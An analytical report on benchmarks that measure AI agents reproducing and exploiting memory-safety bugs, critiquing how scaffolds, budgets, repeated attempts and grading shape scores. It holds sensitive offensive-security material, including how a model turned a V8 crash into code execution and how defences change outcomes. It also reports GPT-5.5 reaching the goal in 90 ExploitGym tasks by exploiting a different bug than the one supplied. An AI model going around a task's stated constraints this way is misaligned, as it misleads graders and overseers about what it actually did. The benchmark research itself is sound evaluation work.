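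Small gaps in the table mean little. Lee and colleagues ran o3-mini in SWE-agent five times and got an average of 30.0 percent with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Two runs of the same setup would typically differ by about nine points, although they take the standard deviation as a sign that their results are stable.

### How much can a better system add?

Companies that build security agents have a commercial interest in the answer to this question. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* reports a 90 percent improvement on CyberGym from designing a better system around existing models. The company developed the system on 50 tasks and recorded the success rate after each change.

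| System | Success rate on the 50 tasks |
|---|---|
| Baseline with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
| Baseline with GPT-5 | 30% |
| Explaining how the benchmark runs a PoC | 38% |
| Letting the agent add debugging output and recompile | 41% |
| Giving that job to a separate agent | 48% |
| Adding helper agents for small subtasks | 51% |

Before depthfirst added the explanation in the third row, agents often concluded that the test setup was broken when a plausible PoC failed to crash the program, and they stopped trying. The explanation told them that the right input would crash the program, so they kept working. The ability to recompile helped little at first because the agent rarely used it. depthfirst then created a separate agent that traced the input from the fuzz target to the faulty function and added debugging output along the way, before the main agent began writing PoCs.

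The finished system solved about 53 percent of roughly 1,320 other tasks. The 90 percent figure compares this with the 28 percent that Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.5, so it reflects a change of model as well as system. Anthropic also limited spending to $2 a task, and depthfirst does not state its own cost. Starting from depthfirst's GPT-5 baseline, the improvement on the development tasks is 70 percent (from 30 to 51). With 50 tasks, the individual steps of a few points could be chance, but the total gain is less likely to be. The system also did as well on the larger set as on the development tasks.

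depthfirst acknowledges that its system, designed for CyberGym, isn't directly comparable with general agents. Soon after the evaluation, Anthropic reported about 50 percent for Opus 4.5, so a new model came close to matching the gain from system design. The company expects the two kinds of improvement to add up, but gives no result for its system with the newer model.

An independent result supports the more modest claim that a scaffold's design matters. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, tested what a scaffold should do when a long run fills the model's context. They kept the tools and the one-hour time limit the same and changed only how the scaffold handled the history.

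| Handling of a long history | CyberGym score | Runs that exhausted the context |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 52.1% | 18.7% |
| Simply truncate it | 45.6% | 24.5% |
| Summarize when the context is 80% full | 54.5% | 10.4% |
| Summarize when it is 90% full | 58.1% | 7.0% |
| Summarize when it is 95% full | 56.8% | 8.2% |

The summary keeps confirmed evidence, failed attempts and open hypotheses, and drops repeated logs and search results. The best and worst methods differed by 12.5 points. Like Shi and colleagues' result, this suggests that agents fail tasks by filling their context with text they don't need. But the test favors summaries, because Yang and colleagues had trained the model, OpenAegis, on runs that used them.

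Another model, GLM 5.2, also received written instructions for a general vulnerability analysis procedure. With the instructions and 15 minutes per attempt, its average success rate was 46.5 percent, compared with 43.3 percent when it had a full hour but no instructions. GLM 5.2 almost never used the procedure's guided exploration without the instructions, but did so in nearly every run with them.

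Outside security, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found that scaffold effects shrink as models improve. GPT-4o's scores on SWE-bench, a test of resolving reported software issues, ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 percent depending on the scaffold. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2 to 77.6 percent, a narrower spread even though it covers two models. Scaffold effects may also shrink for finding memory errors, but the comparisons of complete scaffolds on CyberGym, CyberGym-E2E and SEC-bench described above all use models from 2025 or earlier.

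### The same scaffold with different models

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models in OpenHands, and their CyberGym scores ranged from 0.1 to 17.9 percent, a much wider spread than the four scaffolds produced with GPT-4.1. Three of the models had been trained specifically to solve SWE-bench tasks in OpenHands, but none scored above 2.0 percent, so familiarity with a scaffold evidently doesn't make up for lacking the skills a task needs.

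Yang and colleagues also found large differences between models. In one scaffold with a one-hour limit, Qwen 3.5 scored 29.6 percent, GLM 5.2 scored 43.3 percent and Kimi K2.7 scored 51.7 percent. OpenAegis, which is Qwen 3.5 after further training on successful security runs, scored 58.1 percent. Some of the training tasks came from ARVO, which also supplied most of CyberGym, so part of the 28.5-point gain over Qwen 3.5 could come from training on bugs that are also in the benchmark, unless the team removed the overlap.

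In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran twelve configurations of Qwen models, all small enough for a single graphics processor, on ten CyberGym tasks. Each configuration attempted each task three times in the same scaffold. The weakest succeeded in 12 of 30 runs and the strongest in 21. Storing the models' weights at lower precision to make them smaller had no clear effect on what they solved. Every configuration solved most of the six easier tasks, so only the other four distinguished them.

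García-Carrasco and colleagues read the agents' records and found that in almost every run they examined, including the failures, the agent had named the vulnerable function and stated the right hypothesis about the bug. The agent turned that hypothesis into a working input only in the successful runs. The correct localization is unsurprising, because CyberGym's description often reveals the location. One model can therefore score higher than another on CyberGym without being any better at localization.

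Reasoning effort also affects the result. Wang and colleagues ran four models with and without extended reasoning on a random subset of 300 CyberGym tasks. For GPT-5, whose reasoning can't be turned off entirely, they compared the minimal and high settings.

| Model | Reasoning off or minimal | Reasoning on or high |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.3% | 17.3% |
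| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 22.0% |

GPT-5 solved 43 more tasks with high reasoning effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved five more with reasoning on. A comparison at their lowest settings would have put Claude far ahead. Turning reasoning on also raised the budget, because the agents could write more text within the same limit of 100 actions. Under a tight spending cap, more reasoning can lower the score, which may be why GPT-5 did worse with high effort in T2L-Agent.

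### How a spending cap changes the ranking

Shi and colleagues varied how much each agent could spend on a CyberGym-E2E task. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent reached S3 from source code alone. Each model ran in its maker's scaffold, with a 90-minute limit.

| Model | $1 cap | $2 cap | $5 cap | $10 cap | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 11.0 | 19.2 | 34.1 |
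| Sonnet 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 10.6 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 4.4 | 8.1 | 14.5 | 20.7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.7 | 11.9 | 17.4 | 22.6 | – |

Opus 4.5 ranked last with a $1 cap per run, third at $5 and close behind the leaders at $10. It costs much more than the other models for the same amount of text, and more than half of its runs hit the $10 cap. Without a cap, it scored well above the other models' $10 results, though they might also have improved without one. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, gained almost nothing between $5 and $10.

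A capped score helps someone decide how to spend a fixed budget, but it depends on a model's price as well as its ability, so it goes out of date when prices change.

Shi and colleagues also report diminishing returns from longer runs. Gemini 3 Pro fits that pattern, gaining 8.3 points when the limit rose from 30 to 60 minutes and 1.8 points from 60 to 90. But Opus 4.5, with no spending cap, gained 9.3 points and then 10.9, so its 34.1 percent is probably not the most it could achieve. The effect of a time limit also depends on how fast the model runs. García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled CyberGym's usual one-hour limit because it cut off the slower models more often, which would have distorted their comparison of model sizes.

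The budget matters much less when the agent starts with a crash. Removing the $10 cap raised Claude Opus 4.6's end-to-end score by 24.7 points, but its patch-only score by only 1.7. With the cap, GPT-5.4 scored 28 points higher than Opus 4.6 end to end, so most of that gap could come from Opus 4.6 reaching the cap during its search.

### Does feedback from a failed run help?

An agent can also spend its budget on a second attempt. Shi and colleagues had Claude start over on tasks it had failed, with a summary of the failed run, an analysis of the files it produced and an explanation of why they failed. The overall S3 score rose from 34.1 to 41.2 percent for Opus 4.5 and from 10.6 to 15.4 percent for Sonnet 4.5.

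These gains of five to seven points are measured across all tasks. Of the tasks it had failed, Opus 4.5 recovered about 11 percent (7.1 of 65.9 points), and Sonnet 4.5 recovered about 5 percent (4.8 of 89.4). Shi and colleagues credit the feedback, because agents that retry without it mostly repeat their mistakes. But they give no score for a second attempt without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from simply trying again.

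### Why a union is not a success rate

Results such as the 18.4 percent for four scaffolds are union scores, which count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Suppose that a benchmark has ten tasks, and that an agent always solves two of them, solves another four half the time, and never solves the remaining four. In a single run, it solves on average:

2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 tasks, or 40 percent

If it makes four attempts at each task and any success counts, its chance of solving one of the uncertain tasks rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent. On average it then solves:

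2 + 4 × 0.9375 = 5.75 tasks, or 57.5 percent

The agent is no better than before, and the four attempts use four times the budget. Four scaffolds that behaved identically on average would raise the score by the same amount.

Some of the gap between 9.4 and 18.4 percent on CyberGym must therefore come from luck. Wang and colleagues' comparison can't separate luck from real differences between the scaffolds because it has no control with four runs of a single scaffold. *Harness-S* (2026), a study of scaffold design, includes such a control, comparing one run in each of several scaffolds with the same number of runs in its base scaffold.

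A better scaffold may also raise the single-run success rate without enabling the model to solve any new tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) reports such a case in a test where the model classifies descriptions of symptoms by disease. An improved scaffold made the model succeed more reliably, but the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly.

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) shows how much the budget can change a CyberGym score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 28.9 percent of tasks in one attempt with a $2 limit, and 66.7 percent at least once in 30 attempts with no limit. The 30 attempts cost about $45 per task, or $1.50 each, so repetition probably explains more of the gain than removing the limit. If the model had a 28.9 percent chance on every task, it would have solved more than 99.9 percent of them in 30 attempts. But it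 failed a third of the tasks every time, so the benchmark mixes tasks the model can solve with repeated attempts and tasks beyond its ability.

Anthropic argues that repeated attempts better represent a motivated attacker, who can keep trying. That is reasonable when the attacker can tell which attempt worked, but CyberGym's agents can't always tell. In the GLM-5.3 run, about one in ten of the final PoCs that crashed the old version failed the differential test. A developer who has to pick one answer needs the single-run rate.

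### What makes two scores comparable?

GLM 5.2 scored 43.3 percent on CyberGym in Yang and colleagues' test, and GLM-5.3 scored 85.3 percent in the run by Ding and Wu. The newer model had four hours per task instead of one and worked in a different scaffold, so the scores alone can't show how much of the 42-point difference comes from the model. Comparing two results requires at least the following information, along with the model's version and reasoning setting:

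- The scaffold, its version and its tools. Ding and Wu used Claude Code 2.1.235 with web access off. Tools can matter in unexpected ways. García-Carrasco and colleagues gave their agents no compiler, but the source files for one task happened to include a compiled copy of the program, and 27 of 36 runs used it to test inputs.
- The caps on money, time and actions. A score with no spending cap may still have a time limit, as Opus 4.5's 34.1 percent did.
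- The number of attempts, and whether the score is an average or a union. Ding and Wu allowed one attempt per task.
- The set of tasks. The smallest model in García-Carrasco and colleagues' study, with 4 billion parameters, succeeded in 47 percent of its runs on ten selected tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.9 percent of all 1,507, but the small model is not the better one. Leaving out part of a benchmark can also be harmless. depthfirst used only the ARVO tasks, and the same choice would have changed GLM-5.3's score by less than a point.
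- The information the agent received. GPT-4.1's CyberGym score ranged from 3.5 to 17.1 percent depending on the level.
- The treatment of refusals and interrupted runs. Ding and Wu repeated attempts that failed because of an API or server error, but kept the agent's own failures. A safety filter that blocks a request could fall into either group, and the choice can matter a great deal. On CyberBench, where refusals count as failures, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 19 points higher with relaxed safeguards.

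## What do the scores say about whether a bug can be exploited?

The scores contain almost no information about whether an attacker could exploit a bug to take control of a program or read its data, rather than just crash it. CyberGym grades agents on producing a crash, SEC-bench on a crash or a patch, CyberGym-E2E on a patch, and T2L-ARVO on a list of lines of code. An agent could get full marks on all four without considering what an attacker could do with any of the bugs.

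CyberGym comes closest to testing exploitability at Level 3, where the agent receives the developers' fix. Wang and colleagues say this level tests whether agents can turn a published patch into an exploit, as attackers routinely do. But the differential test still determines the score, so the agent only has to trigger the crash.

### The automatic security label

OSS-Fuzz bases its security label on the sanitizer's report and the functions active at the crash, not on what an attacker could achieve. Mei and colleagues aimed to validate that each bug in ARVO has a security impact, but their pipeline applies only the differential test.

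The label can make a bug look more or less serious than it is. If a fuzz target calls a library in a way that no real program would, the crash looks like any other overflow, although no attacker could reach it. A serious defect can also go unlabeled because it happens to cause only a mild symptom. ARVO can't be used to measure how often this second error occurs, because it excludes every issue without the label.

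For the same reason, the label is useless for grading an agent's answers. All 6,138 bugs in ARVO have it, so an agent that always answered "security bug" would be marked correct on every one.

Wang and colleagues justify CyberGym's focus on memory errors partly by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that such errors account for more than 70 percent of high-severity vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to study memory errors, but it doesn't show that a typical memory error is severe. Suppose a company has 1,000 memory errors, 70 of them severe, and 30 severe bugs of other kinds. Memory errors then make up 70 percent of the severe bugs, but only 7 percent of the memory errors are severe.

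### Most CyberGym crashes are reads

The three kinds of crash in the table account for about 60 percent of CyberGym. In each, the program reads memory it should not read or uses memory it never filled in. The last column gives the main thing a person would need to find out to judge whether the bug can be exploited.

| Kind of crash | Share of CyberGym | Approximate number of tasks | What the consequences depend on |
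|---|---|---|---|
| Read past the end of a heap block | 30.4% | 458 | Where the extra bytes end up |
| Use of an uninitialized value | 19.0% | 286 | What the memory held before, and what the program does with it |
| Wild read, from an address unrelated to any valid block | 10.8% | 163 | Whether the attacker can choose the address |

The GraphicsMagick bug is a read past the end of a heap block. Without a sanitizer, the program would probably continue with a meaningless repeat count, and the worst result might be an animation that loops for far too long.

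Heartbleed, a bug disclosed in 2014 in the encryption library OpenSSL, was also a read past the end of a heap block. OpenSSL sent up to 64 kilobytes of extra bytes back to the requester each time, and they could include passwords and private keys. AddressSanitizer puts both bugs in the same class. Its report gives the size of the bad read and the line where it happened, but someone has to read the code that follows to find out where the bytes go next.

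Out-of-bounds writes are more often dangerous, but their effects also depend on context. In the invented table program, the file's author chooses the 48 bytes that overflow the block. Nothing happens if those bytes land on unused memory, but an attacker may be able to take over the program if they land on data that controls what it does next.

### Why so few of the bugs have a CVE number

Mei and colleagues could link only 221 of ARVO's 6,138 bugs (3.6 percent) to an entry in the public CVE catalogue. The other 96 percent are not necessarily harmless, because a bug gets an entry only when somebody requests one, usually to warn users of a released version. OSS-Fuzz tests new code daily, so developers can often fix a bug before it reaches a release, when there are no users to warn. Some developers also fix memory errors without requesting an entry.

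CyberGym's 34 zero-days show that the scores are loosely connected to whether a bug can be exploited. Only four had CVE numbers when Wang and colleagues published the final paper, although some of the bugs had been in the code for years. Others may have received numbers since.

A CVE number is also weak evidence that a bug can be exploited. The CVE catalogue records reported vulnerabilities without requiring a working attack, and many of them only make a program stop. The share of bugs with CVE numbers is therefore a poor estimate of the share that can be exploited, and it could be too high or too low.

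### What a sanitizer build hides

A sanitizer stops the program at the first error, so nobody sees what would have happened next. In the table program, AddressSanitizer stops execution at the first of 12 bad writes, so its report can't show what those writes would have overwritten.

AddressSanitizer also changes the surrounding memory. It puts off-limits bytes between blocks and delays the reuse of freed ones. In a normal build, another object may sit directly after the overflowed block, or a new object may already occupy the freed one. How serious the bug is often depends on which object is there, and the sanitizer's report doesn't identify it.

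Shipped programs also have defences that make an attack harder without removing the bug. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) moves a program's code and data to unpredictable places each time it runs. A stack canary is a secret value that the program checks before a function returns, to detect an overflow that has reached the function's saved state. With these defences, a bug that would otherwise give an attacker control may cause only a crash. But a bug that only discloses memory can become valuable because it can reveal where code and data are.

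Users run a library as part of an application, not through a fuzz target. The application may reject the input before it reaches the library, or may not use the faulty feature. It may also run with high privileges on untrusted files, which would make the same bug much worse.

### ExploitGym: from a crash to an attack

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) does test exploitation, and it starts from many of the same bugs. For each of 898 known vulnerabilities, it gives an agent an input that already triggers the bug. The agent must turn that input into an exploit that runs code the attacker should not be able to run.

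The benchmark has three parts:

- 520 bugs from 161 projects that OSS-Fuzz tests. Most come from CyberGym. The others are bugs in the same projects that people found by other means, such as reading the code, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote PoCs for them.
- 185 bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.
- 193 bugs in the Linux kernel.

The team had to rebuild every OSS-Fuzz program without its sanitizer, because the sanitizer would have stopped every attack. It also dropped targets, such as the mruby interpreter, that already gave scripts access to files and system commands. An attacker who can run a script there gains nothing from a memory error. The same bug could be serious in a product that blocks this access, but CyberGym counts both cases the same way.

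Each task's target holds a secret value that an agent can obtain only by running code with privileges it should not have, so submitting the value proves that an attack worked. A model then reviews the record of the run to check that the agent used the supplied bug and not some other weakness. Two models were tested as reviewers on 58 runs that people had also judged. GPT-5.5 agreed with the human verdicts on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56.

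Agents had two hours and one attempt per bug, with the defences off. The team then reran each model's successes with standard defences on. The table gives the number of bugs exploited.

| Model | OSS-Fuzz projects (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All 898, defences off | All 898, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 (17.5%) | 45 (5.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 (13.4%) | 21 (2.3%) |
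| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 (6.0%) | 3 (0.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 (1.7%) | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 (1.3%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 (0.8%) | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 (0.4%) | 0 |

Mythos Preview reproduced 83 percent of CyberGym's bugs from a description. Here it was given a PoC and exploited 21 percent of the bugs from OSS-Fuzz projects. With defences on, it exploited 25 of those 520 bugs, or 5 percent. The two sets of bugs overlap without being identical, but reproducing a bug is evidently much easier than exploiting it.

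Scores have risen fast since then. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI reports 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber and 48.5 percent for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra adapted for security work. The time limit and defences may have differed from those in the table, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### A harmless-looking crash in V8

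One of ExploitGym's V8 bugs shows how misleading a symptom can be. ClusterFuzz reported it in October 2025 with a five-line PoC. The PoC fails an internal consistency check that V8 performs only in builds meant for developers. In a normal build, the same script produces an ordinary JavaScript error message and corrupts no memory. Someone who judged the bug by running the PoC on a normal build could reasonably have called it harmless.

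GPT-5.4 ran the PoC, got the harmless error and then examined the code behind the failed check. The PoC used an undefined value, but the model found that the fault was broader. V8's compiler assumed a value was a string when it might not be. When a different kind of object replaced the undefined value, the normal build read memory it should not have. After 71 minutes and about $16, the model had turned the bug into an attack that ran code on the target.

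GPT-5.4's attack no longer succeeded when Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched the defences, ASLR and V8's sandbox, back on. The bug's severity therefore depends on its cause and the setting in which it is attacked, and the original PoC showed neither.

Judging exploitability in this case also depended on root-cause analysis, because the agent could see the danger only after it understood the defect well enough to predict what other inputs would do. An agent that looked for a fix near the failed check would have had no reason to consider other kinds of object.

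### The exploitability stage in OpenAI's Linux pipeline

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a pipeline that searches the Linux kernel for bugs, confirms them, separately assesses whether they are exploitable, and then writes patches. The pipeline targeted local privilege escalation, in which someone with a limited account on a computer gains full control of it.

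Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the system began with 2,308 suspected flaws and reproduced 1,724 in isolated environments. It produced 1,169 working exploits, which came to 948 distinct vulnerabilities after OpenAI merged variants of the same bug. It also produced 291 demonstrations of leaked information.

A positive verdict could be checked directly by seeing whether the exploit gave the attacker full control. The agents' exploits had to work on virtual machines running a standard Linux distribution with its security protections on, and OpenAI did not weaken the setup. Researchers reviewed the results before sending them to the kernel's maintainers. When the ten-day project ended, the kernel had fixes for 61 of the vulnerabilities. A fix shows that the maintainers saw a bug worth repairing, but it doesn't independently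 confirm that the exploit works.

If each exploit belongs to a different reproduced flaw, then 68 percent of the reproduced flaws led to one:

1,169 ÷ 1,724 = 67.8%

The other 555 reproduced flaws had no working exploit. Some may have caused information leaks, but there were only 291 leak demonstrations, so at least 264 flaws had neither an exploit nor a demonstrated leak. A CyberGym-style rule would count all 1,724 reproduced flaws as equal successes. The 68 percent exploit rate is also a poor estimate for OSS-Fuzz crashes, because OpenAI's system was looking for bugs that give an attacker control, while a fuzzer records any crash.

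The negative verdicts had no comparable check. The 555 flaws may include bugs that no attacker could use and bugs that the model could not exploit in the time it had. OpenAI's July run with GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 distinct vulnerabilities. Three months later, the newer model exploited more than five times as many, even though developers had been repairing the kernel in the meantime. Some of that increase comes from finding more bugs, so it doesn't measure how many of July's negative verdicts were wrong, but it is a reason not to trust them.

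### Two opposite mistakes

A person or model that judges severity can dismiss a serious bug, which leaves users exposed while developers work on something else, or exaggerate a harmless one, which wastes maintainers' time. Maintainers already have to sort through more reports with the same resources, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). In that project, security engineers review the AI's findings first.

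Reproduction scores don't measure either mistake. Suppose a benchmark has 100 bugs, 20 of them exploitable, and two agents each reproduce 85. If asked, the first would call every bug exploitable and the second would call none exploitable. Both would have a reproduction score of 85 percent, even though the first would wrongly call 80 bugs exploitable and the second would miss all 20 that are. A simple accuracy score for these exploitability judgments would also be misleading, because the second agent would be right 80 percent of the time. A useful test would have to report the two error rates separately.

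In ExploitGym, Wang, Schiller and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after deciding that a bug was not exploitable. Opus 4.7 averaged 14 minutes per bug and exploited 7 bugs, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and exploited 15. Some of the bugs are probably impossible to exploit, so some of Opus 4.7's early verdicts may have been correct, but the team did not count how many were wrong.

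People dismiss bugs too. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known Firefox bugs were more severe than people had reported.

Grading itself can inflate the scores. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret value in 210 ExploitGym tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different bug from the one supplied. In some cases the agent came across a more powerful bug nearby, and in a few it concluded that the supplied bug was unusable and looked for another. Without the second check, all 90 supplied bugs would have counted as exploitable. CyberGym's differential test can also pass a PoC that triggers the wrong bug, but that error affects only a reproduction score.

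### Failure to exploit does not prove that a bug is safe

Bugs can't be labeled harmless in an answer key just because strong agents failed to exploit them. In ExploitGym, the seven models together exploited 190 different bugs in their two-hour runs. Six-hour runs by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 brought the total to 239, so 49 bugs that no model had exploited in the two-hour runs turned out to be exploitable with more time.

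A model's failure to exploit a bug doesn't show that the bug is safe. Opus 4.6 exploited only 16 bugs in six hours, nearly all of them within the first 30 minutes. Someone who had only that model could reasonably have concluded that further effort was pointless and the remaining bugs were safe. Mythos Preview exploited 204 in the same time, and its total was still rising at the end. If GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5 percent covers the same 898 bugs, it exploited about 435, nearly twice as many as all the earlier agents combined.

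Anthropic saw an even sharper change on a set of Firefox bugs, where Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. Almost every "not exploitable" label based on the Opus 4.6 results would have been unreliable within months.

Agents also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the bug. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 percent of ExploitGym's tasks. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and when the team switched OpenAI's usual safety filters back on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts. ExploitGym counts only attacks that run code, so a bug like Heartbleed, which leaks secrets without giving the attacker control, would count as a failure. This matters a lot for a collection in which most crashes are reads.

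### What a test of exploitability would need

A test of exploitability could reuse the bugs in ARVO and CyberGym, but it would need new labels. Each label would have to state which application uses the library, who supplies the input, which defences are on, and what the attacker is trying to achieve. The same bug could then have several labels, as the V8 bug does with its defences on and off.

Within a given setting, four labels would cover most cases:

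- **Control:** someone has a working exploit that runs unauthorized code. A program can check this, as ExploitGym does.
- **Disclosure:** someone has shown that an attacker can obtain data the program should keep private. A program can check this too, by placing a secret in memory and seeing whether it comes out.
- **No useful effect:** an expert has given a specific reason why the bug can't help an attacker, and another expert has checked it. For example, every application that uses the library may limit the length before calling it.
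- **Unresolved:** nobody has an exploit or a convincing reason why none is possible.

The third label is the hardest to obtain. In the GraphicsMagick example, an expert would have to follow the repeat count through the program and show that it affects only how often the animation plays. That is feasible for a small bug, but for a write past the end of a block in a large program, it may be impossible to rule out every use an attacker could find. Many bugs would stay unresolved, and a benchmark should leave them out of the score instead of counting them as harmless. The remaining bugs would be easier to judge than average, so the measured error rates would probably be too low for new crashes.

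The test would also need pairs of bugs with the same type of crash but different labels, such as two heap over-reads of which only one discloses a secret. Otherwise an agent could do well by copying ClusterFuzz's first guess, which is based on the type of crash. That guess would also make a good baseline, because an agent that can't beat it has added nothing to the sanitizer's report.

An agent should explain its verdict. If it calls a bug dangerous, it could state what an attacker controls and what they could do with it. If it calls a bug harmless, it could name the check or limit that protects the program, and a grader could then remove that protection or try to get around it. If a later model exploited a bug that everyone had considered safe, researchers could also check the old answers to see which agents had relied on the wrong assumption.
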